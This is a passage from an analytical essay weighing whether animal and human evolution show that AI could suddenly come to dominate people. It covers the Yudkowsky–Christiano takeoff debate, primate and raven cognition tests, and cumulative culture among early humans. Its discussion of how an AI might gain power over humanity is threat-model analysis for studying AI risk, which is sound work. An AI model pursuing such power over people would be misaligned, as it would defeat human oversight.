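Comparing more species might help to decide between the curves. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the number of neurons increases by about the same factor from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees as from chimpanzees to humans. He puts both increases at roughly fourfold, which is higher than the counts above, but the argument depends only on the two being similar. Chimpanzees have far less control over monkeys than humans have over chimpanzees, which fits a threshold better than a power law.

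This makes it hard to conclude from chimpanzees both that great power could appear suddenly and that further gains of the same size would follow. A threshold would explain the sudden appearance, but crossing it once is no reason to expect another such gain. A steep power law predicts further gains but fits the monkeys badly. The two conclusions could both be true if there are more thresholds above the human level, but chimpanzees are no evidence for that.

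Yudkowsky thinks the most likely one-time gain is the ability to build up knowledge across generations, which may account for much of human power. But he argues that humans may be barely past that threshold. They pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas AIs could copy themselves and transfer whole skills directly. He also considers the objection that a species might get most of the benefit from being able to share knowledge at all, and little from doing it better. Against this, he notes that printing seemed to bring greater gains than speech or writing had. He doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

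He also has an argument that doesn't rely on comparing two species. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed the brain to do the same work with fewer neurons. If extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would then favour a smaller brain, which would use less energy. Instead, the brains of human ancestors kept growing, so the benefits of extra thinking must have continued to outweigh the energy it required.

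That is decent evidence against sharply falling returns while brains were growing. But those returns are measured in surviving offspring, not power over the world, and Yudkowsky says the argument gives little idea of how large they were. He also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now, which suggests that selection for larger brains has not been strong recently.

### Christiano's objection

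Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that very powerful AI will arrive gradually, because somebody can usually make a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone makes the full version. He expects the world economy to double within four years before it ever doubles within one year. Humans look like a counterexample, since no species with a slightly worse civilization came before them. Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's answer to this objection in full and examines it closely.

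Christiano answers that natural selection was not favouring the abilities that later made humans powerful. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore have been available but unused for millions of years. Natural selection cannot favour a trait for its usefulness to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if the group gains a great deal. Once circumstances changed and selection began to favour these abilities, they could improve very quickly.

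AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful from the start. If a simple change would make an AI much better at science or engineering, they have every reason to make it as soon as they can, so unused improvements should not accumulate. Alexander compares chimpanzees to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Such a jump could only happen at a company whose boss had shown little interest in profit.

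Christiano adds that his explanation limits how much we can learn from the human case. Let *s* be the probability that changes in selection would have produced a jump like the human one even if intelligence had no special tendency to jump. Seeing the jump can then raise the odds that intelligence has such a tendency by a factor of at most 1/*s*. The odds can at most double if *s* is 1/2, and rise at most twentyfold if *s* is 1/20. The limit therefore depends on how plausible his explanation would have seemed to someone who had never heard of humans.

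### Replies from Ngo and Yudkowsky

Ngo thinks the objection is plausible but "far from fully convincing". He considers three possible reasons why chimpanzees have so little language, imitation and teaching, and roughly estimates the probability that each is the most important. He gives 45 per cent to Christiano's explanation, that selection did not directly favour these skills. He gives 40 per cent to the skills not being much use to an animal with a chimpanzee's other abilities, and 15 per cent to their being too complex for such an animal to evolve.

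The second possibility would allow sudden gains even if selection had favoured culture throughout. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The skill will then reach 1/(1 − *p*) learners on average, including the first who gets it wrong. At 90 per cent accuracy that is 10 learners, at 95 per cent it is 20, and at 97.5 per cent it is 40. As accuracy nears 100 per cent, small improvements in memory or attention make knowledge last much longer. An AI could likewise improve steadily at several skills and suddenly become much more useful once they were all good enough to work together.

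Ngo also doubts that developers will find every simple improvement quickly. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential book criticized an early version of them. He suspects that nobody who had seen only chimpanzees would have predicted how much they could gain from culture. Developers also don't design most of what goes on inside a modern AI. They set a training target, and an automatic process adjusts the system to meet it. If the target is whatever is easiest to measure, training could miss important abilities for the same reason that evolution did.

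Ngo puts the chance that humans will continually pursue *all* simple but powerful changes at only 30 per cent. Christiano's argument doesn't require them to pursue every one, since gradual progress could survive a few oversights. Ngo mentions a reason to expect that it would. People can fill in for whatever an AI does badly, so an AI with large gaps in its abilities can still be useful, whereas an animal with such gaps would die.

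Yudkowsky replies in Yudkowsky and Christiano that the human case is evidence about minds themselves, whatever selection favoured. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not many of them separated humans from chimpanzees. The resulting brains had been selected for making stone tools and outwitting rivals, yet they were also capable of nuclear engineering. He concludes that some fairly small change must improve a mind in many areas at once, and that AI developers might come across one too. He accuses Christiano of arguing from ignorance, by showing that AI development differs from evolution and then assuming, without further evidence, that it will go smoothly.

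Yudkowsky concedes that general ability should develop along a somewhat different path if people are aiming for it. He also finds it very plausible that AI will first become general with a design less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain, and so be weaker than humans at that point. But he doubts it would stay weak for long once a company gave it 100 times as much computing power.

Yudkowsky is right that humans prove such a change to be possible, and Christiano's objection does not touch this. But it is a proof that something can happen, and it says little about how often or how soon. On the question of suddenness, Christiano has the better of the argument. Developers test each new model on science, programming and other skills that selection on chimpanzees largely ignored, and they sell the weaker models while they work on stronger ones. Ngo's points leave room for jumps when an idea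 goes overlooked or several skills come together, but they are mostly arguments about how AI research works, and would be just as good if chimpanzees had never existed. Alexander, who followed the whole debate, also came away thinking that the chimpanzee example should not carry much weight. Quintin Pope rejects it entirely, as the title of his essay makes plain: *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (A "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden leap in what AI systems can do.)

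Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what happens before superintelligence arrives. If progress is gradual, people would have a chance to study weaker systems and governments would have time to react. But gradual progress could still end with AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees, and people would then be no less dependent on it than if progress had been sudden.

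## Apes, toddlers and ravens: whether intelligence is a single scale

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how AI will progress, but both treat intelligence as something that a species or a machine can have more or less of. Anyone who says that an AI could be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees makes the same assumption. This assumption raises the questions of whether one scale can rank different species at all and, if it can, whether a higher rank lets one species dominate another.

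### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

The obvious way to rank species by intelligence is to give them all the same test. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) put together 16 tasks called the Primate Cognition Test Battery. They gave it to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old and the orangutans six. None of the participants had seen the tasks before, and each spent three to five hours on them over several days.

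The researchers wanted to distinguish between two explanations of human ability. If humans have more general intelligence, with better memory and faster learning, children should lead by a similar amount on every task. If humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, young children should lead only on social tasks. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school, so formal teaching could not explain their results.

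Ten tasks tested understanding of the physical world (space, quantities and causality). The other six tested social skills, including "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others perceive or want. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Group | Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Remember where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Space | Find a reward after it moves out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
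| Space | Follow a reward when the tray turns | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Space | Follow a reward when the cups change places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Quantities | Choose the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Quantities | Choose the larger amount after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Causality | Find a reward from its rattle | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Causality | Find a reward from the bump it makes | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Causality | Use a stick to get a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
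| Causality | Choose the tool that would work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| Social learning | Copy a solution that a person demonstrates | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | Use a person's look, point or marker as a clue | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Communication | Show a person where a reward is | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Communication | Allow for where a person is looking when asking | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Theory of mind | Look where a person looks | 45 | 22 | 17 |
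| Theory of mind | Tell which cup a person is trying to open | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68 per cent on the physical tasks, and orangutans averaged 59 per cent. On the social tasks, children averaged 74 per cent, chimpanzees 36 per cent and orangutans 33 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the hypothesis that humans evolved specialised social skills, and no support for the hypothesis that humans have greater general intelligence.

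The averages depend a lot on how the tasks are grouped, because each group counts equally within its half of the battery. Social learning is a single task with three trials, yet it makes up a third of the social score and accounts for about two-thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees. The tie on the physical tasks is also partly due to the stick task, which each participant tried only once. Without it, the children's physical average would rise to about 73 per cent and the chimpanzees' would be 67 per cent.

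Herrmann and colleagues noticed that the children did better on the other three causality tasks. They allow that a general grasp of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, may be what sets humans apart. A tie between toddlers and much older chimpanzees also does not mean that adults of the two species reason equally well about objects. The researchers attribute most of the adult human lead to what children later learn from their culture.

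### Monkeys, lemurs and ravens

If brain size determined an animal's place on a scale, monkeys should do worse than apes on these tasks, and lemurs worse than monkeys. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. Chimpanzees beat the macaques on space and both monkey species on causality, but the causality gap came mainly from the stick task, which no monkey solved. The apes had no significant lead on quantities, social learning or communication, and the macaques beat both ape species on theory of mind.

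*The lemur baseline* (Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler, 2020) tested three species of lemur, which are more distantly related to humans than monkeys and apes are. One was the grey mouse lemur, whose brain has a volume of about 1.6 cubic centimetres, compared with 368 for a chimpanzee. The lemurs did worse than apes on the physical tasks, mainly the spatial ones. On the social tasks as a whole, there was no significant difference among the three lemur, two monkey and two ape species compared.

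Ravens are a harder case for anyone who ranks animals by how closely they are related to humans, since the ancestors of birds and mammals diverged some 300 million years ago. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted the battery for beaks, dropped the stick task and tested eight ravens they had raised by hand. The ravens scored well below the apes on space but close to them on everything else. They already scored this way at four months old, and their scores changed little over the following year. Yet four species of parrot, also reputed to be clever, did no better than chance when another team gave them the battery.

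### Whether the tests measure the same thing

Some of the tasks probably don't measure what their names suggest. Taken at face value, these results would put a mouse lemur level with a chimpanzee in social understanding, and a raven far above a parrot. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020) reach much the same conclusion in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. Some tasks, such as remembering where food was, were too easy to separate the species because every primate did well. Others were too hard for reasons that have little to do with thinking. A lemur's hands, for example, are poorly suited to raking in food with a stick.

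The copying task has a more serious problem, because a human gave the demonstration, so only the children were watching a member of their own species. Children also tend to copy adults even when some of the steps are pointless, which chimpanzees do much less. That tendency may be an important fact about humans, but it is odd to score it simply as better problem-solving.

Guessing is also a problem, because an animal that chooses between two cups at random gets food half the time and so has little reason to pay attention. Schubiger and colleagues describe an experiment in which marmosets followed a person's pointing much better with nine containers than with two. The parrots may have been guessing. Pika and colleagues add that the ravens' experimenters had raised the birds by hand, while the parrots' experimenters had not.

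An animal could pass the theory of mind tasks without understanding other minds. Schmitt and colleagues point out that looking where someone else looks could be little more than a reflex. In the other task, an animal could pick the right cup merely because the experimenter's hand was near it. The division into physical and social skills is also doubtful. According to Pika and colleagues, a later analysis of the original data from chimpanzees and children found no support for it, though it found a separate group of spatial skills.

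The battery is therefore good evidence that toddlers are better than apes at copying a person, but poor evidence of how species rank overall. But if the tests cannot rank species reliably, a neat order could still exist even though the results don't show one.

### Tasks on which chimpanzees match or beat people

Chimpanzees have also done well against adult humans. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes a test in which five numerals appeared on a touch screen for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them. The player then had to touch the squares in numerical order. Random touches would be right only once in 120 attempts on average.

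A young chimpanzee called Ayumu did about equally well whether the numerals stayed on the screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, the last of which is too short for the eyes to move around the screen. Nine university students got worse as the time got shorter, and Ayumu clearly did better than they did at the two shorter durations. His mother, Ai, also got worse and scored below the students' average, so the result reflects Ayumu's exceptional ability more than the ability of chimpanzees in general.

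Ayumu had also practised far more than the students. He had been learning numerals since the age of four, and in this test he had ten sessions of 50 trials while each student had one. The economist Jason Collins, who had publicized the result in 2012, withdrew his conclusion in 2024. His *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024) describes two experiments that gave people practice. Trained people matched Ayumu in the first, and two students surpassed him in the second.

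Practice therefore accounts for the famous comparison, but perhaps not for everything Ayumu could do. In a harder version, nine numerals appeared and the other eight vanished as soon as the player touched the first. At five and a half, Ayumu got more than 80 per cent of these trials right and made the first touch in about two-thirds of a second. No human had matched that combination of speed and accuracy by 2014, according to Martin, Bhui and colleagues in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*.

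Martin and colleagues studied a guessing game. Two players each press left or right without knowing what the other will do. The matcher wins if both press the same side, and the mismatcher wins if they press different sides. A player with a predictable habit will lose to an opponent who notices it. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player could do better by changing how often they press each side.

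When the rewards are unequal, pressing each side half the time may not be the best strategy. Suppose the matcher gets three pieces of food for a match on the left but only one for a match on the right, and let *q* be the probability that the mismatcher presses right. The matcher can expect 3(1 − *q*) pieces from pressing left and *q* pieces from pressing right. Unless these are equal, the matcher can gain by favouring one side. They are equal when *q* = 3/4, so the mismatcher should press right three-quarters of the time, even though only the matcher's rewards have changed.

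The chimpanzees behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. In three games where mismatchers should have pressed right 50, 75 and 80 per cent of the time, they did so 50, 73 and 79 per cent of the time. Humans played only the third game. On average, their choices in it were 13.5 percentage points from the equilibrium, while the chimpanzees' were 2 points from it.

The chimpanzees had used touch screens in earlier experiments and played in pairs of mother and offspring, while the people were strangers who could not talk to each other. The chimpanzees also played many more rounds, though they stayed closer to equilibrium even when the researchers counted only the first 400. Martin and colleagues don't think these differences explain the whole gap. They suggest that chimpanzees may have kept skills in memory and pattern recognition that human ancestors lost as their brains made room for language,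 but the experiment did not test this possibility. No chimpanzee played against a human, either. A player at equilibrium cannot be exploited, but has to depart from equilibrium to take full advantage of an opponent's bad habits.

### One scale or several

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call something smarter than humans without saying in what way. One of his examples was a squirrel that remembers where it has hidden thousands of acorns. In *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* (2016), the primatologist Frans de Waal similarly argued that each species evolved the abilities its way of life required, and that it was unfair to judge a squirrel by whether it could count.

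Many comparative psychologists agree that intelligence is not a single scale. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* argues that there is not "one cognition", but it also credits chimpanzees with considerable cognitive abilities. For example, they seem to anticipate where someone with a false belief will look for an object, and to build their night nests facing the tree where they plan to eat in the morning.

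Chimpanzees and bonobos have different cognitive strengths. In *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010) gave 34 bonobos the same battery. Chimpanzees led by about 14 percentage points on tools and causality, and bonobos by about 12 on theory of mind. No other group of tasks showed a significant difference between the species. On a scale that used only those two groups, the ranking would depend on how they were weighted, and the scores can't be used to decide which weighting is correct. Chimpanzees would rank higher if tools and causality counted for more than about 47 per cent of the total, and bonobos would if they counted for less.

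This problem disappears if one species is better at everything, since every weighting then gives the same order. Adult humans come close to that when compared with chimpanzees on tasks people care about. So Kelly is right that a full ranking of species requires choosing weights, but that doesn't mean every comparison does.

The main evidence for a single scale is that different abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and psychologists call whatever lies behind this *general intelligence*, or *g*. Schubiger and colleagues cite growing evidence of a similar pattern in rodents and dogs, and some evidence in chimpanzees, orangutans and tamarins, though other primate studies have found no such pattern. They also warn that these correlations can have causes other than general intelligence, since an animal that is calm and hungry may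 do well on every task.

A correlation within a species would not by itself rank different species, so supporters of a single scale look to comparisons across species. Schubiger and colleagues describe earlier analyses that pooled the results of many experiments and gave each primate species an overall score. Lemurs scored lowest and great apes highest, and species with bigger brains tended to score higher. The test battery mostly failed to find this order. But the only such analysis that Herrmann and colleagues knew of in 2007 included no social tasks. The pooled experiments also used different methods, and some compared highly trained apes with inexperienced monkeys.

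Neuron counts might explain the ravens' results. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, so a raven may be more capable than its brain size suggests. But the parrots have the same advantage and scored at chance. The comparison also depends on which neurons one counts, as with the elephant's brain. Species probably differ in some general ability, but that ability is probably a loose guide to what any particular species can do.

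### A lead in the abilities that matter

The argument about AI requires only that an AI could be far better than humans at whatever gives one party power over another, whether or not intelligence is a single scale. Carlsmith, for example, listed science, engineering, persuasion and strategy instead of relying on a general idea of intelligence. A squirrel's memory for acorns gives it no power over people. Ayumu's recall may be faster than any human's, but he lived at a research institute where humans decided what he ate and which tests he took.

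This is a good reply to Kelly, and to the objection that an AI might have strange gaps in its abilities, as current systems do. A gap would protect humans only if the AI needed the missing ability and had no other way to get it.

But anyone who gives this reply has to offer reasons for thinking that each ability on the list brings power, as Brock demanded. Without a common scale, it is also unclear what it would mean for an AI to exceed humans by the same margin as humans exceed apes. Someone could still say how much faster an AI would design a drug or a weapon, but could no longer get that figure from the comparison with chimpanzees.

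### Chimpanzees and leopards

Even if a single scale did exist, the rule that the smarter species comes to dominate would still have to hold for animals other than humans. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether it does. It points out that chimpanzees have no control over the leopards and lions that share their habitat, which are presumably less intelligent, and that leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. The writer knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the others.

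The writer disclaims any expertise and cites no field studies, but the objection depends only on the modest claim that chimpanzees do not control the fate of leopards. This goes a little further than Carlsmith's remark about mice. Chimpanzees have no obvious reason to want control over mice, but they would gain a lot from being rid of leopards and have not been intelligent enough to achieve it.

If intelligence alone decided which species dominates, there would be a dominant species in every pair whose members differ in intelligence. Humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and leopards form six pairs. Humans dominate in the three pairs that include them, but in the other three, neither species determines how the other lives. Adding hundreds more animals that depend on human decisions would make the evidence for the rule look overwhelming, but every supporting case would still involve humans. Those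 cases would fit the claim that humans dominate other animals equally well, and that claim implies nothing about AI.

Most commenters on the post replied that intelligence has to pass a threshold before it outweighs strength and teeth. One placed the threshold at the ability to make better weapons than other animals have, such as guns, and someone replied that a bow and arrow would be enough. Someone also suggested that shelter and stored food came first and made weapons possible. On either view, the leopard is not a counterexample, because chimpanzees and leopards are both below the threshold and other traits decide what happens between them.

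The idea of a threshold is reasonable whatever one thinks about AI, since a spear makes a leopard much less dangerous. But humans have already passed any such threshold, so an AI would have to cross another one above it, or have a large enough lead over humans to get the same effect.

The commenters suggested several candidates for a second threshold. Yudkowsky had mentioned that an AI is easy to copy, and they added that it need not grow old and die and could think much faster than people. To illustrate the difference in speed, one commenter imagined waking for one day each month while everyone else lived normally, and expected to be overwhelmed by events after a few such days. The post's writer doubted that passing on knowledge better matters as much as being able to pass it on at all, a doubt Yudkowsky had tried to answer. The commenters' points are reasons to take a second threshold seriously,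 but they are based on the nature of software rather than on animals.

Another commenter objected that being clever doesn't always help in a conflict. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly cannot swerve will beat a rational opponent, who would rather lose than crash. A less intelligent party can therefore win by having fewer options. But a more intelligent one could use the same trick or avoid the contest.

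The post's writer concludes that it is an open question whether a divide like the one between humans and other animals separates humans from future AI, and has seen no good reason to be 90 per cent confident that it does. That seems a fair judgement on the animal evidence alone. Commenters most often attributed the existing divide between humans and other animals to the human habit of building on what earlier generations learned, rather than to weapons or raw brainpower.

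## Early humans: how much of human power comes from culture

If humans owe their position mainly to what earlier generations learned, people who had inherited little knowledge should have had little power, even with brains like those of people today. Early humans provide a rough test.

### The timeline

The oldest fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens*, from Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. The table's dates for the spread of people across the world come from *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011). The dates for farming, cities and writing are round figures from a commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*.

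| Years ago (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 300,000 | Oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils |
| 60,000–50,000 | People spread from Africa into southwest Asia |
| 45,000 | People reach Australia |
| 30,000 | People reach the Arctic Ocean |
| 13,000 | People live almost as far south as the tip of South America |
| 12,000 | Farming |
| 9,000 | First known city |
| 5,000 | Writing |
| 250 | Industrial Revolution begins |

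Farming takes up only the last 4 per cent of this period, and writing less than 2 per cent. Brains had already reached roughly their present size when the period began. Their shape went on changing for a long time, so they may have improved in ways we can't see from skulls. But a late improvement cannot explain farming. People took it up independently in Asia, New Guinea and the Americas, long after their ancestors had separated, so whatever mental ability it requires must be older than that separation.

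The earlier growth of the brain also fits the rise in power poorly. The brain roughly tripled in size between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens*, and over those millions of years human ancestors began using stone tools and fire. *Superintelligence 8*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, quotes a critic who complains that Bostrom ignores this much larger increase, which had no effect comparable to what came later.

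David Chapman, who wrote the online book *Better without AI*, argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, in a passage quoted by another commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. Technologies that gave humans much power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of culture and not because people were born cleverer. He adds that nobody knows much about the part intelligence plays in science and technology. Like Brock, he therefore wants anyone who expects a superintelligence to have "superpowers" to explain which ones and how it would get them. Fluidity (2023), a podcast version of the book, summarizes his advice as guarding against specific harms from specific, plausible powers.

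### How knowledge accumulates

*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. It begins with copying, which lets people learn a technique without repeating the failures of those who developed it. Sometimes a person changes what they copied, perhaps by accident, and others copy the new version if it works better. The group also has to store the improvement in people's memories, in objects or eventually in writing, or it will be lost when the person who made it dies. Larger groups have an advantage because they contain more people who might improve a technique and more who can remember it.

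Boyd and colleagues give the example of a bow that the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic used to hunt caribou. A powerful bow is easy to make from a long piece of springy wood, but these Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler, so their bows had to be short. A short bow bends more sharply and breaks if it is thick. The Inuit therefore made their bows thin and wide, with a backward curve that stores more energy, and lashed a web of sinew along the side that stretches. They probably lashed the sinew instead of gluing it because no glue they had would hold in the cold and damp.

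People can benefit from such a technique without understanding why it works. Long before anyone had heard of vitamins, many cooks in the Americas prepared maize with wood ash or lime, which releases a vitamin and prevents pellagra, a deadly disease.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, one of the three authors of *The cultural niche*, has put the effect of group size into a simple model. In each generation, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person. They typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary with a spread β, so that occasionally a learner ends up better than the teacher. On average, the highest skill in the group then changes in each generation by

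−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*),

where 0.577 is a constant that comes from the assumed shape of the spread. If the typical loss α is five times the spread β, a group needs at least 84 learners to keep the skill from declining. If the loss is eight times the spread, because the skill is harder to copy, the group needs nearly 1,700. Two groups of equally intelligent people could therefore end up with very different technology merely because one was larger. The model assumes that every learner can identify the best person and learn from them, which is optimistic for people scattered over a large territory.

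### Stranded explorers and lost kayaks

Boyd and colleagues argue against a view they associate with the psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker. On that view, people can live almost anywhere because they reason about cause and effect and so can improvise tools and traps to suit new surroundings. If so, clever people stranded somewhere unfamiliar should be able to work out how to live there.

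In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped them at King William Island in Arctic Canada. The crews had a large library and food for three years, but when supplies ran low they set out on foot and all of them died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for almost a thousand years, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

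The comparison isn't quite fair to Franklin's men. There were more than a hundred of them, while Amundsen had six companions and the Netsilik lived in small groups. The island could feed a few skilled families, but it might not have fed a hundred sailors even if they had had the same skills. Scurvy, and possibly lead from their tinned food, had also weakened the men. Still, they spent about two years on an island rich in animals and failed to learn to live off it.

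The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are better evidence, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. When explorers wintered there in 1853 and 1861, the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, so they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams. They remembered that such tools had existed but could not work out how to make them. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

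Tasmania is the most famous case of this kind and the most disputed. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia around the end of the last ice age. Boyd and colleagues write that its tools then gradually became simpler. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had stopped making bone tools and eating fish, and they wore little clothing for such a cold place. Henrich argues that a few thousand isolated people were too few to maintain the more difficult skills.

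Others doubt that Tasmanians lost anything they needed. Seals, shellfish and wallabies may have given them more food for less effort than fish did, and they may have stopped using bone tools when they gave up the fishing or sewing the tools were for. The anthropologist Dwight Read has argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on how risky their food supply is than on population size. Tasmanians also made bark canoes, which they used to reach offshore islands. The archaeological record shows which tools disappeared but seldom whether people missed them, so the Polar Inuit, who we know did miss theirs, are a safer example for the argument.

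Intelligence still matters. Amundsen learned in two winters what the Inuit had taken centuries to develop, and a chimpanzee could not have learned it with any amount of teaching. Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning. They conclude only that intelligence alone cannot explain why humans can live almost anywhere.

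### What chimpanzees and bumblebees can copy

Stewart-Williams, in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, jokes that fishing for termites with twigs is still the high point of chimpanzee culture, as it was ten thousand years ago, though some chimpanzees also crack nuts with stones. A common explanation for this lack of progress is that apes do not copy techniques at all. According to this hypothesis, each animal works out the trick for itself, perhaps after others have drawn its attention to the right place or object, so a group can never acquire a technique that its members could not have invented alone.

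The hypothesis is hard to test because apes keep inventing the techniques that researchers want them to copy. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, a review, includes an experiment in which some chimpanzees eventually discovered the full method, though no one had shown it to their group. A convincing test needs a task that animals fail to solve alone even when they have plenty of time.

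van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, set up such a task for 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and push the drawer back. In three months, with about 75 balls lying around each box, none of them managed it. The boxes then stayed in place for eight more months under looser supervision, and nobody found a ball inside one.

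The researchers then trained one female from each group and let the others watch. Over the next two months, 14 more chimpanzees learned to work the box, all after seeing it done at least nine times. Rachel needed nine demonstrations and went on to solve it 926 times, while Renate saw 406 demonstrations and never solved it.

Chimpanzees learned faster the more solutions they had seen, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers estimate that watching accounted for between 18.5 and 100 per cent of the learning. They also leave open whether the chimpanzees copied the whole technique or only learned which objects mattered and worked out the rest. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn*, another team tried to teach four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary to make and use sharp stone flakes, as human ancestors did more than two million years ago. The chimpanzees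 did not learn to do so, but four animals are too few to show that the species cannot.

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reported a finding similar to the puzzle-box results in an insect with roughly a million neurons. A bee had to push a blue tab aside and then push a red one to reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened one. Even the bees chosen as demonstrators would not push the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. Yet 5 of the 15 bees paired with a trained demonstrator learned both steps without ever getting a reward for the first.

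The five bees that learned the trick all had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes learned it. Bridges and colleagues suggest that a bee following close behind a squeezing demonstrator squeezes too, so it may reproduce the technique without imitating as a child does.

These experiments make it hard to argue that only humans can learn from others what they could not discover for themselves. They don't show that bees or chimpanzees have cumulative culture, though, because people designed both tricks and taught them to the first animals. No chimpanzee improved the method and passed on the improvement. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think a lack of social learning probably isn't what holds other species back. If they are right, the obstacle may be that animals rarely invent something worth copying,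 or that they rely too little on what others do.

Human brains seem to have adapted to culture as culture grew. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports Henrich's view that genes and culture have influenced each other for more than a million years. He thinks the ability to absorb culture is a specialized product of natural selection, not a by-product of intelligence. He also thinks a long childhood evolved partly to give people time to learn what they needed. The body changed too. For example, according to *Limits to Learning*, an essay on AI, muscles became weaker as tools reduced the need for strength.

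It makes little sense to ask what percentage of human power comes from brains and what percentage from culture. People who lack accumulated knowledge are as vulnerable as Franklin's crew, and that knowledge could not exist without the human brain. But almost all the increase in human power over the past 50,000 years came while brains stayed much the same.

### Hunters and large mammals

Chapman's claim that early humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees is too strong, at least for the last part of the period. Chimpanzees never left the forests and woodlands of Africa, whereas people had reached the Arctic Ocean and Australia long before farming began. To survive the winters of northern Eurasia, when temperatures could stay at −20 °C for months, people needed tailored clothing and well-built shelters.

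Many of the largest animals also disappeared after people arrived. Australia lost nearly all its biggest land animals, including *Diprotodon*, a relative of the wombat that weighed more than two tonnes. North America lost about 70 per cent of its genera of large mammals, among them mammoths, mastodons and ground sloths. The American scientist Paul Martin argued in the 1960s that hunters were mainly responsible, and many researchers have agreed since.

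Others blame the climate, particularly in North America, where most of the losses came as the last ice age ended and temperatures changed abruptly. Archaeologists have found few sites where people clearly killed the extinct species, and hardly any in Australia. People may also have lived in North America much longer than Martin supposed, since human footprints in New Mexico are probably more than 20,000 years old. If so, they shared the continent with mammoths for thousands of years before the mammoths died out.

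However, climate alone doesn't easily explain the extinctions, because the same kinds of animal had survived earlier swings between cold and warm periods. The extinctions also came at different times on different landmasses, often after humans arrived. In New Zealand, all nine species of moa (large flightless birds) died out within about two centuries of the first Polynesian settlement around 1300, with no great change in climate. Although the settlers had brought crops, they were few and hunted moa with simple weapons.

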